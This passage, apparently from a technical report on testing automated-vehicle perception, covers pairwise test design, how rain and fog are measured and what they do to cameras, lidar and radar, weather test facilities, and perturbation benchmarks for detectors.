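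*Pairwise testing* requires only that every pair of values, such as dense fog with a wet road, occur together in at least one test. Eight parameters form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of parameters, and each of these has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 448 in total. Each test sets all eight parameters and therefore covers 28 pairs of values, so at least 448 / 28 = 16 tests are necessary. A standard mathematical design covers every pair of values exactly twice in 32 tests, which take less than six hours.

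Some combinations of conditions are impossible, such as heavy rain on a dry road. Engineers have to exclude them and adjust the design, so the final number of tests may differ slightly.

Pairwise testing applies to the Waymo recall for flooded roads. If water depth and speed limit had both been parameters, a pairwise design would have included at least one test of deep water on a fast road.

The argument for pairwise testing comes from ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared failures in several kinds of program. Single values or pairs of values were enough to trigger 97% of the failures in medical devices but only 70% in a web server. It is unclear how well the argument applies to a neural network, whose output can depend on many features of an image at once.

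Most obviously, pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions. For example, low sun on a wet road can dazzle a camera, but only in clear air, since fog would scatter the direct sunlight. The eight parameters have 56 × 64 = 3,584 possible combinations of three values. Each test covers 56 of them, so 32 tests cover at most 1,792, or half, and could easily miss the combination that dazzles the camera.

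Two appearances of each pair are also too few to measure an error rate. If the detector fails on one drive in twenty in dense fog on a wet road, it will pass both tests about 90% of the time (0.95² ≈ 0.90). The average over the 32 tests does not predict the average on the coast either, because the design gives rare and common conditions equal weight. Each level is a band, so a detector can pass at 280 m visibility and fail at 210 m without changing the coverage figure.

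An operational design domain (ODD) contains no events. ISO distinguishes it from a *scenario*, which adds what the road users do, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. Tests can therefore cover all the ODD's parameters but very little of the road users' behaviour. Pairwise testing can find, with few tests, the combinations of parameter values that fail nearly every time. Engineers should then use most of their remaining tests on the conditions that matter most for safety.

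### Are there too many dimensions to specify?

One objection to specifying an environment this way is that eight or even eighty parameters cannot describe a real street. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory, which estimate that fully explaining how sensors respond to weather would require significantly more inputs than existing operational design domain (ODD) schemes contain, even with a perfect simulator.

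At their outdoor test site in Cardington, England, the researchers pointed lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, at three identical targets 16, 53 and 69 m away. On 20 October 2022 the site had a downpour, then moderate rain and then fog overnight. The weather was practically the same for all three targets, but it could strengthen the signal from one, weaken the signal from another and leave the third unchanged. The researchers attribute such differences to small details of the viewing geometry and to water condensing on the sensor and targets, neither of which is listed in an ordinary ODD.

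Their reply is to keep the list short and measure the uncertainty this leaves. Let x be the parameters the specification lists and fixes, and let z be everything else. The detector's miss rate is then e(x, z). Engineers can repeat the test on many days with the same x and report the average miss rate and its spread, s(x). This spread is a definitional uncertainty in JCGM's sense, because it comes from an incomplete description of the conditions.

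For example, suppose the detector encounters 400 independent pedestrians on each of many foggy days, all with the same listed conditions. It misses 8% on average, and the daily miss rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400), or about 1.4 points. Unlisted conditions account for the remaining √(2.5² − 1.4²), or about 2.1 points. Water on the lens is worth adding to the list if it reduces this remainder to 0.5 points, but the engineers can omit wind direction if adding it leaves the remainder at 2.1.

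This makes a short list usable, but s(x) covers only unlisted conditions that varied during the tests. Cardington is flat, low and grassy, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot study mountain rain or wet roads there and are unlikely to see much snow. A spread measured there would be too small for a mountain road, and the data would not show this. The researchers therefore plan to combine several sites, including one with a road surface and possibly a mobile one. This approach works well for places that resemble the test sites, but elsewhere the measured spread is only a lower limit on the uncertainty.

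### Aviation and medical imaging

Aviation already uses the term ODD. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. In it, EASA asks applicants to define the parameters of an ODD for the machine-learning component and to trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system. For software that finds a runway in a camera image, these parameters might include distance, approach angle and the state of the runway markings. EASA put formal specifications for trustworthy AI out for comment in November 2025.

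EASA also requires the training data to be complete and representative with respect to the ODD. It distinguishes an *edge case*, where one parameter has a rare value, from a *corner case*, where at least two do. A sloping runway is an edge case if few runways in the data slope, and a sloping runway at dusk may be a corner case. An engineer who checks each parameter separately will find the edge case but can overlook the corner case.

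In medical imaging, the operating environment includes the scanner, the hospital and the patients. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model on X-rays from two US hospital systems. It ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it 93% of the time on new images from the same two systems, but only 82% of the time on images from a third. A similar network identified which of the two systems an image came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from one of the two, so a model could score well partly by recognising the hospital system.

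The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that makers report performance for relevant subgroups, which can be defined by patient characteristics, clinical site or imaging equipment. Imaging equipment is easier to monitor than a condition such as fog, because a medical image file usually records the scanner model and settings. A hospital has to estimate separately how common the disease is among its patients.

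## Measuring weather and what it does to sensors

The pedestrian detector's specification allows rain below 10 mm/h and visibility above 200 m. To apply those limits, engineers need instruments to measure rain and visibility, and data on how much rain and fog weaken camera, lidar and radar signals. Visibility in metres predicts lidar signal loss in fog reasonably well, but rain rate is less reliable for predicting the loss in rain.

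### Rain rate and drop size

*Rain rate* is the depth of water that falls on a level surface in a given time. The common tipping-bucket gauge funnels rain into a small bucket that tips and empties each time it has collected the equivalent of, say, 0.2 mm of rain. One tip in a minute corresponds to 12 mm/h, so over a single minute this gauge can show only multiples of 12 mm/h. That is too coarse for a one-minute limit of 10 mm/h. A gauge that continuously weighs the water can detect smaller amounts.

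Neither gauge records how large the drops are. The *drop size distribution* is the number of drops of each size in a volume of air. If a cubic metre contains N(D) drops of diameter D, and these fall at speed v(D), the rain rate is

R = Σ N(D) × (π/6)D³ × v(D),

where the sum runs over all the sizes. Many combinations of drops give the same R. Suppose rain falls at 10 mm/h and every drop is 1 mm wide, which means a fall speed of about 4 m/s. Each cubic metre of air then contains about 1,300 drops. If every drop is 2 mm wide and falls at 6.5 m/s, a cubic metre contains only about 100. The small drops together present about three times as much area to a beam of light, so they remove about three times as much of it per metre.

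A *disdrometer* measures the size and speed of individual drops. In the laser type, a thin sheet of light shines on a receiver, and each drop that falls through the sheet briefly dims the light reaching the receiver. Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab (2022) explain in *Wind-Driven Rain Effects on Automotive Camera and LiDAR Performances* that the amount of dimming corresponds to the drop's size, and the duration of the dimming corresponds to its speed. The sheet in their instrument covered 4,560 mm², a little less than the area of a playing card.

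Such a small area makes large drops hard to count. In the standard drop size distribution that Marshall and Palmer published in 1948, the number of drops decreases exponentially with diameter. At a rain rate of 10 mm/h, this distribution implies that only about four drops wider than 3 mm would cross the sheet in a minute. Chance alone would change that count by about two, or half, from one minute to the next. Averaging over a longer time reduces this uncertainty but can blur a short shower.

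### Visibility and the extinction coefficient

Meteorological optical range (MOR) expresses visibility as a property of the air, so it does not depend on anybody's eyesight. If the air removes the same share of a light beam in every metre, the fraction left after x metres is exp(−sx), where s is the *extinction coefficient*. At the MOR, this fraction is 5%:

exp(−s × MOR) = 0.05, so MOR = −ln(0.05)/s ≈ 3/s.

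An extinction coefficient of 0.015 per metre therefore corresponds to an MOR of 200 m.

A *transmissometer* measures this loss directly. It sends a beam to a receiver at a known distance and compares the light that arrives with the amount in clear air. Over a 10 m path, fog with an MOR of 200 m lets 86% of the light through. If dirt on the windows blocks 1% of that light, the reading falls to 187 m. In clearer air with an MOR of 2,000 m, the same dirt lowers the reading to about 1,200 m, because the air removes so little light over 10 m. A longer path reduces this error, but in dense fog it may leave too little light to measure.

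A *forward-scatter sensor* is more compact. It lights a small volume of air, and a receiver to one side of the beam measures the light that droplets deflect towards it. The sensor converts this reading into s using a typical relation between deflected and lost light, which its maker can establish by comparing the sensor with a transmissometer. That comparison is a link in the traceability chain for the visibility reading. The conversion can fail in black smoke, which absorbs much of the light instead of deflecting it. In patchy fog, the air the sensor samples may differ from the air between the car and a pedestrian.

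### How much of a lidar signal survives fog

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, on the way to the target and on the way back. For a target R metres away, the fraction that survives is exp(−2sR). In terms of MOR, this is 0.05^(2R/MOR), so the loss depends only on the ratio of the distance to the MOR. For a target at 50 m, the fraction is 0.05^0.5, or about 22%, when the MOR is 200 m, and 0.05², or 0.25%, when the MOR is 50 m.

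| MOR | Extinction coefficient, per metre | Light left after 50 m, one way | Lidar signal left from a target at 50 m | Range of an invented lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | 86% | 74% | 108 m |
| 200 m | 0.015 | 47% | 22% | 61 m |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 22% | 5% | 42 m |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 5% | 0.25% | 28 m |

The last column gives the range in fog of a lidar that can just detect a person in dark clothes at 150 m in clear air. The returning signal also weakens with the square of the distance, so this range is the R at which exp(−2sR)/R² equals 1/150².

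Fog reduces a lidar's range much less than its signal. At an MOR of 50 m, the fog removes 99.75% of the signal from a target at 50 m, but the lidar can still detect the person at 28 m because a closer target returns far more light. A car at 50 km/h that needs 21 m to stop would still have room. This fog cuts the range by 81%, and the range is more useful than the signal loss to someone who has to set a speed limit.

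These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The fog is equally dense along the whole path.
- Light that a droplet deflects never reaches the receiver. In real fog, some of it returns to the lidar from nearby droplets and can hide the target or produce false points.
- The sensor's window and the target are dry and clean. Pao and colleagues note that the formula does not account for drops on the sensor.
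- The extinction coefficient is the same at the lidar's wavelength as for visible light, which MOR describes.

Car lidars mostly use infrared light with a wavelength of about 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres. Typical fog droplets are several times larger than that, so they remove visible and infrared light about equally. Haze particles can be smaller than the wavelength, and they remove less infrared than visible light, so the table would exaggerate the loss of lidar light in haze.

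Droplet size also affects how much light the fog scatters back to the lidar, so two fogs with the same MOR can differ in how hard they are for a lidar. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) examines how droplet size changes both this backscatter and the loss of light, and how those changes affect a lidar's ability to locate objects.

### Why one rain rate gives many radar losses

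Car radars commonly operate at 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. Raindrops are of similar size, and in this range a drop's effect on the radar beam changes steeply and unevenly with its diameter. Rain rate weights each drop by its volume and fall speed, but *path loss*, the weakening of the beam between sensor and target, weights the same drops quite differently. Two showers with the same rain rate can therefore cause different path losses if their drop sizes differ.

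The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory used measurements of British rain to show that radar path loss can vary at the same rain rate. They took drop size distributions from their own site at Cardington and from a network of 14 disdrometers at various altitudes across the UK, and from each distribution they calculated a rain rate and a two-way path loss for a 77 GHz radar. Plotted against each other, the results formed a wide cloud, while the Marshall–Palmer distribution gave a single line through it. A specification that lists only the rain rate effectively assumes a single path loss for each rate, as the Marshall–Palmer distribution does.

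None of the points for rain at Cardington lay above the line. The researchers' working hypothesis is that points above it come from rain that forms over mountains, which a flat site cannot have. If so, engineers who derived a limit in mm/h from Cardington's rain alone would underestimate the losses in the hills. However, the researchers did not measure the losses directly. They calculated them from measurements of the drops, which they treated as spheres, although large raindrops flatten as they fall.

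The researchers add that the spread matters only near the limit of a sensor's performance. Suppose two showers have the same rain rate but cause two-way losses of 10 and 20 decibels per kilometre (invented figures). At 100 m, the difference is 1 decibel, or about a fifth of the signal. A radar with ample signal would detect a car at that distance in either shower, but it might lose a pedestrian whose reflection it could barely detect in clear air.

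### What the Cardington testbed measured

Cardington is a semi-rural field site in southern England that the Met Office designed for research on fog and the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Osborne, Brooke and colleagues (2026) describe its continuous weather record from 2004 to 2024. For the sensor project, the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory added cameras, lidars and radars facing targets with known properties. Instruments in one area measured fog, droplet sizes and rainfall, while others across the site recorded how much the weather varied from place to place.

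The lidar returns of 20 October 2022 directly test the formula for fog. In fog with an MOR of 200 m, the formula predicts that 62% of the signal survives from a target at 16 m, 20% from one at 53 m and 13% from one at 69 m. All three returns should therefore weaken, the farthest most. In the measurements, however, one return could strengthen while another weakened. No value of s can make exp(−2sR) greater than 1, so something other than the air between lidar and target must have strengthened the return.

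The researchers think condensation probably caused reflectivity to fall at about 17:00, as the equipment cooled in the evening. In *Proof of Concept Study*, Jones, Dudley and colleagues (2020) had already listed several places where rain can interfere before software processes the signal, including a film of water on the vehicle ahead, spray from the road, falling drops and a film on the sensor itself. The extinction coefficient describes only what is in the air, so it doesn't cover the films on the vehicle and sensor.

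The formula still gives a sound estimate of the loss in uniform fog, and engineers need it to separate that loss from other effects. One day of traces is not enough to tell how often surface water causes more loss than the fog does. To find out, someone would have to dry or clean the sensors and targets repeatedly during bad weather, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult at a rural site.

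### Later results and winter tests

The experiment ran from February 2022 to June 2024 (Devoto, 2026). Devoto's July 2026 Met Office presentation, *Machine Learning for Visibility Range Forecasting and Classification*, lists finding the correlation between weather and lidar reflectivity as future work, so the project's central question was still open two years after the measurements ended.

Useful weather is rare in Devoto's data. Of 1,172,997 visibility records, 10,913 (0.9%) had an MOR of 200 m or less. If the records are a minute apart, as their number suggests, those 10,913 cover about 182 hours of dense fog in more than two years, at a site the Met Office chose partly for studying fog. Only some of those hours would also have the right light, wind and target for a particular test.

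Reference instruments need checking too. The raw data included an air pressure of minus 8.9 billion hectopascals, and the longest gap in the record lasted 41 days. Devoto removed negative gusts and pressures outside 800 to 1,500 hectopascals, but did not exclude high gusts, so a recorded gust of 118 m/s would remain. That is nearly twice the strongest gust measured at low level in Britain.

Devoto also trained a model to infer the visibility class from other weather variables, which could help a vehicle without a visibility meter. The model chose the correct class out of six 97% of the time. But Devoto assigned records to the training and test sets at random, so neighbouring minutes of the same fog could appear in both, and accuracy on a new fog is probably lower. A separate forecasting model was tested only on dates later than its training data, and its forecasts had a rank correlation of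 only 0.39 with the measured visibility.

Cardington also had too little snow, so Sim4CAMSens, a UK project in which NPL was a partner, set up a winter site in Scotland. *Why are we testing perception sensors in winter conditions* (TechWorks, 2025) describes the method. The engineers kept the sensors and targets still so that fewer things besides the weather could change. They recorded a reference signal before and after each weather event, when there was no precipitation and visibility was above 2 km. Comparing the bad-weather signal with both references reduces the influence of slower changes in temperature and humidity.

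All the sensors started measuring at the same time every five minutes, and the radars and lidars recorded for 30 seconds (TechWorks' *Modelling, Simulation and Testing of automotive perception sensors*). The shared start time makes the sensors easy to compare, but a two-minute shower has about a 50% chance of falling entirely between recordings.

*Sim4CAMSens*, by the project leader Claytex, reports 16 hours of snow in the first winter, which was unusually warm, and 52 hours in the second. The project ended in June 2025 and has since received funding to continue, according to TechWorks' *Sim4CAMSens project final report* (2026).

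### Making rain and fog

Test facilities avoid waiting for the right weather by producing it artificially. Cerema, a French public agency, runs a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand that is 30 m long, 5.5 m wide and 2.2 m high. It can produce fog with an MOR of 10 to 1,000 m and rain of 10 to 180 mm/h. It can also vary the droplet sizes to resemble continental or maritime fog.

Cerema calculates the average rain rate by dividing the pump's water flow by the area the water falls on. If the sprays cover the whole 165 m² floor, for example, 275 litres a minute corresponds to 100 mm/h. The control system adjusts the pump to keep the flow constant, and staff run regular calibration tests. The flow meter cannot detect whether the water falls evenly. A transmissometer along the chamber is the natural check for fog.

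CARISSMA, a vehicle-safety research centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, has an outdoor test track with 20 sprinklers. Moving them changes how much rain falls where, so engineers have to measure the rain on the track itself. The European ROADVIEW project did this at both facilities. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, report the results:

| Facility | Rain rate set, mm/h | Rain rate measured, mm/h | Difference |
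|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| Cerema | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| Cerema | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| Cerema | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| Cerema | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A sensor that passes a test at a nominal 50 mm/h may thus have been exposed to only 31 mm/h at one site and 39 mm/h at the other. Errors in the rain instruments and in the choice of measuring points may also contribute to these differences, along with the sprinklers. A laboratory can avoid most of the problem by reporting the measured rate with its uncertainty.

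REHEARSE, a dataset of sensor recordings in artificial rain and fog, comes from the same two facilities. At CARISSMA, the targets stood 27, 55, 82 and 109 m from the sensors, and a satellite positioning system located them to within 2 cm. In Cerema's chamber, the farthest target was 28 m away. Denser fog can partly make up for the short distance, because a target at 28 m in an MOR of 50 m loses the same share of its lidar signal to the fog as one at 56 m in an MOR of 100 m. But the nearer target appears twice as tall in a camera image, so a detector finds it more easily.

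### Does artificial rain resemble real rain?

Artificial rain can fall at the right rate but have drops of the wrong size and speed. Even without air resistance, a drop falling 2.2 m from rest would reach only 6.6 m/s, whereas a 3 mm raindrop normally falls at about 8 m/s. A nozzle can make up the difference by spraying downwards. Otherwise, the drops stay in the air longer, so the same rain rate puts more of them between the sensor and the target.

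Xia and colleagues measured this effect in an enclosed single-lane test track. They placed a disdrometer at 45 points in a 2.4 m by 7.2 m area under one group of three nozzles. They compared the drops with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. In natural rain, larger drops fell faster. The nozzles produced many small, slow drops, and in places drop size had little relation to speed.

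The rain rate was uneven too. With the facility on its "drizzle" setting, the average rate along six parallel paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. Moving a target sideways by a metre or two could therefore more than double the rain rate. The wettest paths also had some of the least realistic drops.

Xia and colleagues describe each path by an equivalent natural rain rate, an uncertainty and a realism score, where a higher score means a closer match to natural drops. They also checked whether the number of lidar points from a dummy at 20 m, and the strength of the reflection, matched those in natural rain of similar intensity. The path with the most realistic drops scored 0.69 but failed this check because the lidar received too many points. Xia and colleagues preferred two paths that scored 0.43 and 0.46 but had steadier rain and lidar results closer to those in natural rain.

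The method is useful because it compares both the weather and the sensor's response with nature. One of the preferred paths has an equivalent rate of 11.54 ± 0.31 mm/h, where 0.31 mm/h is the uncertainty of the path's average. The rate varies from point to point along the path with a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h, so a target at one point may receive noticeably more or less rain than the average.

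Uneven and unrealistic rain could explain some odd results. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment by Montalban and colleagues in Cerema's chamber, in which the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain increased and then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. Montalban's team attributed the recovery to a different set of nozzles, which changed the drop sizes and the spray pattern, so plotting the points against rain rate alone could be misleading.

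### Rain on a moving car

Most of these tests keep the sensor still, but a moving car drives into drops that would otherwise fall in front of it. Pao and colleagues used a small wind tunnel to blow rain at a camera and a short-range lidar behind a transparent cover. They combined three rain intensities with simulated driving speeds of 50, 75 and 100 km/h.

The camera image lost focus as either rain or speed increased, while the lidar got worse only in heavier rain. When the amount of water hitting the cover was held constant, higher speed helped the lidar because its signal recovered faster after each drop.

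The study's conversion from natural rain to rain on the sensor needs an independent check. It gives a ratio of 1.4 at 50 km/h and 10 at 100 km/h, a sevenfold increase. By simple geometry, doubling a car's speed at most doubles the water that its front sweeps up per second. The drops in the tunnel also hit the cover at only 25 to 32 km/h. The experiment is therefore better evidence that water on the cover matters than of how much it matters at a given speed.

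### Choosing between natural, artificial and simulated weather

Natural weather has real drops, wet roads and condensation, but engineers cannot schedule or repeat it. They can repeat artificial weather on demand, but only over shorter distances and with less realistic drops. Simulation can cover thousands of combinations quickly, but its results are only as good as its model of the sensor. NPL's *Improving safety in automated vehicles* argues that standard virtual tests require reliable evaluation of the uncertainties in these models.

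The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory suggest connecting the three. A few outdoor sites would test well-understood reference sensors over long periods and in many kinds of weather. Artificial-weather facilities would test similar sensors, and engineers could compare the two sets of readings. If a reference lidar loses 30% of its signal in natural rain of 20 mm/h but 45% in a chamber at the same rate (invented figures), the chamber's rain is too severe to represent natural rain for that lidar. A manufacturer could then test a new sensor in the chamber within days and allow for the difference, if the new sensor responds to drops similarly.

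For rain of 10 mm/h, the simulator could sample hundreds of the drop size distributions that disdrometers have recorded at that rate, instead of using one, then report the spread in the sensor's range. This would show whether the unlisted drop sizes matter for the vehicle's decisions. The simulation would not include water on the lens unless someone had measured and modelled that too.

### From a weaker signal to a missed pedestrian

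A weaker signal does not necessarily cause a detector to miss an object. In *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications*, Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2025) tested seven object detectors on daytime images from BDD100K, a large public collection of dashboard-camera footage. They compared 2,903 images labelled as rain with 27,365 labelled as clear, overcast or cloudy. None of the detectors had been trained on BDD100K.

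The main score was average precision, which rises towards 1 as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Rain hardly changed it. The score for Faster R-CNN, the best detector, fell from 0.39 to 0.38, while the score for a medium-sized version of YOLOv8 rose from 0.311 to 0.313. Brophy and colleagues conclude that rain does not systematically harm detection.

The average again hides differences between object sizes and between types of error. On a stricter version of the score, which also rewards precise rectangles, the detectors generally scored lower on large objects in rain and slightly higher on medium-sized ones. One detector's score on large objects dropped from 0.512 to 0.448. The detectors confused one class with another less often in rain, but most of them placed their rectangles less precisely.

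Brophy and colleagues examined the images for an explanation. In rain, colours were less vivid and backgrounds lost detail while objects kept it, so the objects may have stood out more from their surroundings. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they did not alter the backgrounds to see whether detection changed. They also tested only these image properties for significance, not the detection scores, so a change of 0.002 could easily be chance.

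The study's most serious limitation is that its "rain" label covers drizzle, downpours, drops on the windscreen and wet streets after the rain has stopped. Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in heavy rain and 10% in all other conditions, including dry weather. If heavy rain makes up a tenth of the images labelled as rain, the miss rate for the label is 12%, and the effect of rain looks small. The study is good evidence that detectors can cope with the ordinary mixture of wet-weather images, but it cannot support a limit of 10 mm/h because nobody recorded the rain rate.

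RainSense, the natural-rain dataset that Xia and colleagues used for comparison, records the rain rate. It contains 728 groups of measurements in rain of up to 20 mm/h, with dummies 20 and 40 m from the sensors. Such data could link rain rate to miss rate, although a stationary dummy is easier to define as a test target than a person with an umbrella.

Brophy and colleagues also lacked pairs of images showing the same scene with and without rain, so their wet and dry streets may have differed in traffic or location. For fog, *FogDrive* (2026) provides such pairs by adding fog in software, at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. It calculates each pixel's new brightness as I = Jt + A(1 − t), where J is the original brightness and A is the brightness of the fog. The fraction of light that survives the one-way distance d between the object and the camera is t = exp(−sd), where s is the fog's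 attenuation coefficient. For a pedestrian at 50 m, the three fog densities preserve about 40%, 22% and 5% of the original contrast. In the densest fog, the lidar's usable range drops sharply.

Each pair has the same traffic and location, so any change in a detector's score comes from the added fog. The dataset leaves the radar signal unchanged because a synthetic fog effect would introduce an artefact rather than reproduce a real failure. All three visibilities are below the pedestrian detector's 200 m limit, so they could show how quickly it fails outside its rated range. Its makers would need thinner fog to check the limit itself.

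## Perturbing sensor data in controlled steps

The software fog in FogDrive is a *perturbation*, a controlled change, of a stated kind and size, to a system's input or sensor. Engineers can apply thousands of perturbations to existing recordings, including some that no weather chamber produces, such as a lost video frame. They then have to show that the stated size is meaningful and that the detector reacts to the perturbation as it would to the real disturbance.

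### From the scene to the model

Light from a pedestrian passes through the air and a lens to the image sensor, which converts it into electrical charge. Electronics turn the charge into pixel values and compress the image before the neural network receives it. Each stage can distort the signal.

| Stage | Possible disturbances | How to state their size |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Darkness, glare, a van hiding part of the pedestrian | Illuminance in lux; hidden share of the body |
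| Air | Haze, fog, rain | Extinction coefficient per metre; drop size distribution |
| Lens and mounting | Dirt, water drops, poor focus, misalignment | Share of the lens covered; angle in degrees |
| Image sensor | Noise, motion blur, ageing | Electrons of noise; blur length in pixels; loss of sensitivity in % |
| Processing | Compression, dropped or late frames | Bits per pixel; frames lost per minute; delay in milliseconds |
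| Whole sensor | Broken cable, overheating, power loss | Which sensors fail, and for how long |

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), an open-source Python package from the software company Kitware, simulates many of the camera disturbances. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* matches each risk to a function where one exists. The toolkit has functions for haze, poor focus, noise and drops on the lens, but none for a failing video feed or an unstable frame rate.

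Disturbances also differ in how long they last. Noise changes from frame to frame and mostly causes short gaps in detection that tracking software can fill. Dirt stays in the same part of the image and can hide a person for several seconds, so a test that moves the dirt in every frame is too easy.

### Changing the data and keeping the label

Engineers perturb an image by changing its pixels by a stated amount, then run the detector on it again. They score the result against the rectangles that annotators drew around the pedestrians in the original image. The rectangles are still correct because the pedestrians have not moved, so any difference in the score comes from the perturbation, as with FogDrive's pairs.

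The same method works for a lidar's *point cloud*, the set of three-dimensional points it records. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) simulate fog in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* by keeping each point at distance d with probability exp(−αd) and adding false points near the sensor. If α is 0.02 per metre, about 82% of the points at 10 m remain, compared with 30% at 60 m.

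Some perturbations make the original labels wrong. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test suite for software that counts people in crowds, adjusts the labels whenever a perturbation changes which people the software should count.

A tutorial by RichardWebster and Veenhuis, *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, demonstrates the procedure on one drone image with 30 strengths of haze. They first check the test software by confirming that zero haze gives a score of exactly 1. As the haze thickens, the score falls almost linearly and reaches zero at a haze factor of about 2.5. The reference is the model's own 23 detections in the clean image, so objects it missed there do not lower the score. The score measures how stable the detections are and would be the same if some of them were wrong.

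Their second test adds as many as 275 water drops to the lens. The results are noisier because they depend on where the drops land, so RichardWebster and Veenhuis recommend repeating the test with different random placements.

### ImageNet-C and its successors

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich set the pattern for such tests in 2019 with ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions at five severities to a standard set of photographs, producing 75 altered versions of the set. The corruptions were three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, and changes to brightness, contrast, shape, pixel size and compression. Anyone could test a new model on the same images and compare it with older ones.

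Researchers have since adapted the design to driving. *DRIVE-C* (2026) applies 12 corruptions at five severities to video from forward-facing car cameras. For lidar, *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) uses Robo3D, an existing suite whose eight corruptions include wet ground, crosstalk (stray pulses from another lidar) and a switch to a different model of sensor.

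Test suites for cars with both cameras and lidar also test what happens when one sensor fails. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) removes all lidar data, narrows the lidar's field of view, or blacks out camera images. Its simulated fog affects both sensors, as real fog would, while its simulated darkness affects only the camera. *MSC-Bench* (2025) combines different faults, such as a camera crash with lidar crosstalk.

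*MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its own camera-and-lidar model scored 74.9 on clean data and an average of 68.5 over 20 corruptions, a loss of 8.5%. Missing lidar points, one of those corruptions, lowered the score by less than 1%, so some of the other corruptions must have lowered it by more than 8.5%. The test set is called nuScenes-C, a name Robo3D also uses for a different set with eight corruptions.

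*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) compared several models that combine camera and lidar data. All of them lost more accuracy with corrupted lidar data than with corrupted camera images, and they lost the most when both were corrupted. This suggests that the models rely heavily on lidar, but the researchers would need to corrupt the camera and lidar data equally strongly to be sure.

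### Why "severity 3" is not a unit

Severity levels only rank versions of the same corruption within the same suite. DRIVE-C's five levels correspond to settings of 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the steps between them are not all equal. According to CrowdCC's documentation, the same level does not represent the same difficulty across types of corruption.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) demonstrates the problem using software that searches drone images for missing people. At severity 3, the benchmark's smoke and dust leave almost the same contrast in the image (0.0475 and 0.0489), but one detector found 39% of the people in the smoke and only 6% in the dust.

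The same severity level can also damage some images more than others. AegisBench scales motion blur to the size of the frame, so severity 3 is a blur of 100 pixels in one dataset and 16 in the other. In both datasets, most people are within the same size range in pixels, so the 100-pixel blur does far more damage.

The results also depend on the software used to simulate a perturbation. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied three published or simplified fog simulations to the same lidar recording, each at three strengths. On average, the obstacle detector kept 95% of its original detections with one simulation, 88% with another and 77% with the third. "Fog, averaged over three severities" therefore does not define a measurand.

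Using physical quantities avoids much of this confusion. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also state their low-light levels in stops, where each stop lost halves the light. Their severity 3 is a loss of 4.47 stops, which leaves 4.5% of the light. They describe smoke by its *optical depth*, the extinction coefficient multiplied by the distance. An optical depth of 1.39 lets a quarter of the light through, and for a person 50 m away it corresponds to a meteorological optical range of about 108 m. An engineer could compare that range with a visibility meter's reading, although the range would not distinguish smoke from dust.

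### Deriving blur from speed and exposure time

NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* explains that the toolkit can use pyBSM, a library that models how light reaches a sensor and how the sensor records it. The user can then enter physical properties, such as pixel spacing or the strength of air turbulence, whereas NRTK's haze factor has no unit.

Motion blur shows what a physical description adds. Suppose the pedestrian detector's camera has a focal length of f = 1,500 pixels and an exposure time of t = 0.02 seconds at dusk. The car drives straight ahead at v = 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). A pedestrian stands Z metres ahead and X metres to the side, so their image is fX/Z pixels from the centre. As Z shrinks during the exposure, the image moves outwards by approximately

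b = f × X × v × t / Z².

For a person 3 m to the side and 15 m ahead, the blur is 5.6 pixels, or about a tenth of the person's width in the image. At 60 m ahead, it is 0.3 pixels.

In a bend, the camera also rotates. If it turns at ω = 10° per second (0.175 radians per second), the rotation causes a blur of f × ω × t = 5.2 pixels at every distance. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide appears 50 pixels wide at 15 m but only 12.5 pixels wide at 60 m, so the bend blurs the distant person by about 40% of their width. A uniform blur of 5 pixels is therefore reasonable for this bend but much too severe for distant pedestrians on a straight road.

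Reducing the exposure to 5 milliseconds cuts both the blur and the light to a quarter. The loss of light halves the ratio of signal to *shot noise*, the random variation in the number of light particles that arrive. A suite that tests blur and noise separately cannot show which exposure is best. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) also warns that applying such effects one after another may not reproduce what happens when they occur together.

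### Real sensors are not nominal

These calculations assume that the camera matches its data sheet. In AutoSens' interview *Measuring Trust*, Paola Iacomussi, a senior researcher at INRiM, Italy's national metrology institute, argues that simulations of automated driving commonly treat sensors and environmental conditions as "nominal", without considering their uncertainty or its effect on the software that uses the data. A sensor's response changes with weather, ageing, misalignment, accidents and maintenance.

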